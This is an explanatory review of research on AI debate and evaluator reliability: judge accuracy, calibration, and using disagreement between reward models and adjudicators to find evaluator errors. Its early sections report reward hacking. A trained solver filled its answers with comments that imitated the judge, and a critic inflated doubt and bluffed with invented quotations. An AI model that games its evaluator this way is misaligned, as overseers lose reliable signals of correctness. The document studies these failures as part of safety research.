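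Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

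The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even with the limit, the critic learned to earn reward by raising doubt. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share that went against the solver. One of the critic's main tactics was to pick at ambiguities in the wording of a problem. This rarely won a majority of the verdicts, but it sometimes changed a few, which earned part of the reward. The critic learned the same tactic even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

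With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver's replies became more aggressive. In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately itself. The difficulty was therefore mostly in convincing the judge, and it may be easier for a critic to exploit a judge than to inform one.

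Researchers can optimize debaters with less compute by generating many attempts and keeping those the judge prefers. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), using 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual logic. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker Qwen model as the judge.

In coding, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critiques that most damaged the solution's chances gave no further measurable benefit. A reply from the solver helped in coding and visual logic but reduced accuracy in formal proof. The experiments used so few problems that they could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics. They also selected among existing attempts, which can't show what a model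 would learn over a long training run.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. In this form of debate, the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. Stronger AI models judged the final subclaims. Neither player learned reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent and the prover's behaviour barely changed.

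Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are basically mismatched with what ordinary training can learn. A simpler explanation is that the models were too weak for the task, as the subclaims in the sample debate had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou also describe players exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation. The experiment also didn't measure obfuscation, so it provides little evidence about whether the protocol prevents it.

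No published experiment seems to have trained debaters for long against human judges, or counted how often trained debaters produce obfuscated arguments. The problem Barnes and Christiano found in debates between people therefore remains largely untested in trained AI systems.

### Measuring whether debaters inform the judge

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would have been without it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time before reading the debates and 79 per cent afterwards. Comparing debate with no debate shows whether the procedure helps overall, and a further comparison with a single adviser shows whether having an opponent helps.

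Researchers need to repeat both comparisons as debaters get stronger. If the judges' accuracy rises, greater skill is helping the truthful side more, but if it falls, the debaters are probably getting better at exploiting the judge. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human debaters raised accuracy from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and lowered it from 80 to 74 per cent with a single adviser. The differences were too small to establish either trend, but they were in the direction that supporters of debate hope for.

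Calibration shows whether judges know when they might be wrong. Michael and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 11 percentage points after debates and 17 points after sessions with a single adviser. But even in debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time. Measuring calibration before and after a debate would show whether the debate made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

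Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish overconfident judges from undecided ones. Suppose two judges each get 75 of 100 debates right. The first is 95 per cent sure every time. The second is certain and correct in 50 debates, can't decide in the other 50, and gets half of those right by guessing. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for long debates. Ignoring the penalty, the first judge averages −1.14 and the second −0.5. The first judge therefore does worse than someone who always answers "50 per cent", who would score −1.

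The second judge's doubts show which debates need more work. The developer can ask for another round, break the disputed claim into smaller ones, or find a judge who knows more. If nothing resolves the doubt, the developer can discard the verdict. Michael and colleagues hoped that debates too complex to follow would end in this kind of stalemate, with the judge undecided instead of confidently wrong. But declaring a draw still gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary experiments, the results were no better than without a critic.

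None of this helps with the first judge, who never asks for help. Another round gives a debater another chance to use whatever misled the judge, and a rule that sends only uncertain verdicts for review would miss all of this judge's errors. The developer has to test confident verdicts on questions with known answers, find out what the mistakes have in common, and change the procedure or the judge's training to address it. The word limit on critiques was one such change, and directing judges to particular evidence might be another. In the detective debates, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

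## Using disagreement to find and correct evaluator errors

An objective that seeks out an evaluator's mistakes does harm when those mistakes become training labels or rewards, but it can help a developer who wants to correct the evaluator. Suppose two reward models prefer different answers to the same question. If one answer is better, exactly one of the models is wrong, and a more reliable adjudicator, such as an expert, a program that checks answers, or a stronger model, can determine which. The question may be too odd to be worth training on, but the adjudicator's judgment is still evidence about both models.

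### Choosing the answers on which reward models differ most

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, ranked ten reward models in this way:

1. They took questions from six benchmarks and rewrote them to be harder and more varied, so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them before. They sampled 1,000 questions and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
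2. Each reward model scored every answer. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every two reward models, A and B, they chose the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy.
4. The adjudicator, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better answer in each pair. A reward model won if it had preferred that answer and its opponent had not.
5. A Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking, with reward models in place of outputs.

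The discrepancy in the third step is

|(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|,

where A₁ is model A's score for the first answer, and so on. If A gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.3, and B gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so the adjudicator made 450 judgements. Comparing every pair of answers to every question would have taken 10,000.

| Reward model | Ranking score | Agreement with the adjudicator |
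|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.49 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.27 | 74.8% |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.19 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 37.6% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | −0.51 | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.01 | 26.0% |
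| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.06 | 24.9% |

When two models prefer different answers, the adjudicator agrees with exactly one of them, so the agreement rates average about 50 per cent however good the models are. The last model's 24.9 per cent therefore doesn't mean it does worse than chance on ordinary comparisons. It ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with fixed questions and answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may overestimate how well a reward model handles unfamiliar cases.

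They also trained a reward model on 4,500 adjudicated pairs, which raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 0.568 to 0.599. The model improved most at recognising ties and judging mathematics, but got worse at judging safety and whether an answer stays on topic. They compared the trained model only with its earlier version, so the gain could come from the extra labels rather than from how they chose the pairs.

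### Checking the adjudicator

Luo and colleagues gave 200 of the disputed pairs to two other language models and to three researchers, who decided by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the other models on 95 and 96 per cent of the pairs and with the researchers on 94.5 per cent, which is good evidence that most of the verdicts were not arbitrary. The language models could not declare a tie. If Claude and the researchers had chosen independently at random on toss-ups, they would have disagreed on half of them. They disagreed on 5.5 per cent of all the pairs, so at most 11 per cent could have been toss-ups.

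Agreement can also come from shared tastes. In one of the printed cases, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs. One reward model preferred the shorter answer and the adjudicator preferred the longer one. Luo and colleagues present this as a failure by the reward model, but many readers might prefer the shorter answer too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all judges cannot be identified from their scores alone. If every judge rates an answer one point too high, the scores are the same as for an answer that really is one point better. An adjudicator can reveal the error, but if it mistakenly rates an answer one point too low, every judge appears to have overrated that answer by one point.

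Afrin and Shihab propose using two adjudicators whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a language model, and counting an error only if it shows up against both. Two language models may not be enough. When they compared two from different families, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

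### Disputed cases and ordinary ones

The ranking by Luo and colleagues hardly changed when they repeated the procedure with new questions, while rankings based on ten random pairs for each match varied much more. But a stable ranking based on disputed cases can still be a poor guide to ordinary ones. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Model A is right | Model B is right |
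|---|---|---|
| 100 largest disagreements | 90 | 10 |
| 900 smaller disagreements | 300 | 600 |
| 9,000 agreements | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| All 10,000 | 8,890 | 9,110 |

Model A is right in 90 per cent of the selected disputes, but model B is more accurate overall. B may have a rare but severe weakness, such as overrating very long answers, while A makes many small mistakes. The better model depends on the use. Training a language model against B could make such a weakness common, but B would be better for sorting ordinary answers. Checking only disputes also misses the 500 comparisons that both models get wrong.

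An older experiment found a similar problem with test sets built from hard examples. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model to filter the examples and tested others on what remained. The ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model did the filtering. On two of the datasets, almost all the tested models scored between 35 and 45 per cent, so a few answers could change the ranking.

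### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

An adjudicator can also correct a reward model while it is in use. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* pairs a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 6,800 human comparisons. It reads a question with two answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. It also estimates how unfamiliar the comparison is:

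u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ).

Here φ is a list of features of the question and answers, Σ measures how uncertain the model is about the weights of those features, and λ is a scaling factor. Σ shrinks as the training comparisons provide more Fisher information. With a single feature equal to 1 and λ = 1, u is about 1.005 if the comparisons provide 100 units of information about that feature's weight, and about 1.41 if they provide one.

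If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or declares a tie. Otherwise the reward model's prediction stands. A familiar comparison between two equally good answers has a low u and stays with the reward model, because a stronger judge can't remove irreducible uncertainty. Estimating u takes one run of one model, so it needs much less compute than an ensemble.

The researchers tested this on two benchmarks with known answers. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

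| Threshold | Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
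| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At every threshold, selecting pairs by uncertainty gave higher accuracy than selecting them at random. However, the judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, so comparing equal numbers of calls overstates the advantage. On RewardBench, about 540 seconds of computing gave 90.6 per cent accuracy with uncertain pairs and 89.1 per cent with random ones, a lead of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 at an equal number of calls. Sending every pair to the judge took 1,113 seconds.

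The benefits were smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1 per cent without the judge, 28.5 per cent when the judge received random pairs, and 29.8 per cent when it received uncertain pairs. Variation between training runs could explain differences of this size.

Like other rules based on uncertainty, this method misses the reward model's confident errors. Sending the judge a few random low-uncertainty pairs would help find them.

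### When the instructions are at fault

Sometimes evaluators disagree because their instructions allow more than one answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to look for faults in model specs, the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

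Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers used a language model to rate how far each answer favoured each of two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of these ratings for the value on which the models differed more. Three of the twelve models then judged whether answers from the five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published spec.

A majority of judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1 per cent of random requests and 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate was 9.7 per cent for requests with the highest disagreement scores and 0.7 per cent for those with the lowest. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. For example, the spec told models to assume good intentions but also to avoid helping with harm. When a request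 had both legitimate and dangerous uses, a refusal could break the first principle and a helpful answer could break the second.

These percentages don't show how often disagreement marked a real ambiguity, because no person checked a representative sample. The five models could also have failed because of their training, or the judges could have been wrong. Any two judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. Zhang and colleagues did read some of the judges' disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the spec. One judge accepted a science curriculum that left out evolution because it contained nothing false, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate.

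Clarifying the instructions is a more direct test, since it should remove any disagreement that ambiguity caused. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents that cover many borderline cases, including one of over 300 lines for harassment. When two models judged whether a user intended harassment, disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) also made a panel of models more consistent, both by rewriting ambiguous rules and by telling the models how to interpret them.

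Three leading models still disagreed 191 times under Berlin and Swanda's detailed rules. The researchers read a random sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different part of the same document, but they don't report a percentage. Greater consistency also doesn't make the labels right, because a precise rule can still produce the wrong label.

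### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. People clearly disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers examined samples of the disputed pairs and recorded every likely cause of disagreement, so one pair could have several.

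| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Real ambiguity in the request therefore contributed to only about a fifth of the disagreements, and differences of taste were more common. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating these differently from mistakes. Developers can reduce mistakes by clarifying the task, but they should record differences that come from people's beliefs and experience.

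An AI adjudicator can hide disagreement between people. In MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed. A developer who saw only its verdicts could not tell that people were divided.

Asking each evaluator more than once can separate indecision from disagreement between evaluators. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each person whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. They average the two replies into a number x, which is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and ½ if the replies conflict. With x̄ as the average over all the people,

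4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x.

The left side is the total disagreement, from 0 to 1. On the right, the average measures people's own indecision and the variance measures how much they differ from one another. If everyone is at ½, the total is 1 and all of it comes from indecision. If half are at 1 and half at 0, the total is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between people. Simulated people are only a rough substitute for real ones. Over 20 university speech policies, the ambiguity rankings from simulated and real people had a correlation of 0.48.

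### Testing a batch of selected cases

A developer can use these ideas to check whether a selection rule finds correctable errors or mostly confusion:

1. Take 100 cases chosen by the rule and 100 random cases from the same pool, and mix them so that nobody knows which are which.
2. Ask the evaluator about each case twice, some time apart and with the order of the options reversed.
3. Give each case to the adjudicator without the evaluator's answers. Let it reply that the answer depends on how one reads the instructions, or that it can't tell.
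4. Where the adjudicator reports an ambiguity, rewrite the instructions to fix one reading and ask both again. If they now agree, the wording was probably the cause.

The random cases are necessary because selected ones can't show the evaluator's ordinary error rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a sample that over-represented answers people had rejected. The resulting estimate of average satisfaction stayed biased no matter how many labels the researchers added.

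The numbers in the next table are illustrative. "Changed" means the evaluator gave different answers on the two occasions. Its first answer counts as its verdict.

| Result | Selected, same answer twice | Selected, changed | Selected, total | Random, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right | 30 | 5 | 35 | 88 |
| Corrected error | 25 | 10 | 35 | 6 |
| Real ambiguity | 8 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Adjudicator can't settle it | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

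The rule finds almost six times as many errors as random selection, so the adjudicator handles about 3 cases per error instead of 17. But it also finds 30 cases with no usable answer, compared with 6 for random selection. A training set that included all 100 of the evaluator's original answers would contain 35 wrong labels and 30 arbitrary ones.

The 25 errors that the evaluator repeated are the most valuable to find, because asking it again would never have revealed them. The developer should look for what they have in common and retrain the evaluator on the corrected answers. For the 10 errors where the answer changed, averaging several answers or giving the evaluator more time may be enough. The 18 ambiguities need better instructions, and the developer should leave the 12 unsettled cases out of training until a better source can settle them.

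The adjudicator's mistakes matter most in the random batch because real errors are rarer there, just as false finds dominate when red-teaming a safe model. If the adjudicator wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the evaluator's correct answers, it will report four or five false errors in the random batch, which could be most of the six reported there, but only about two among the 35 in the selected batch. A second adjudicator with a different source of knowledge should therefore check every error reported in the random batch before the developer uses the batch to estimate the evaluator's ordinary error rate.

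Another selected batch might contain 7 correct answers, 8 corrected errors, 45 ambiguities and 40 unsettled cases. The rule would then find barely more errors than random selection, and most of its high scores would come from questions that even the adjudicator couldn't answer.
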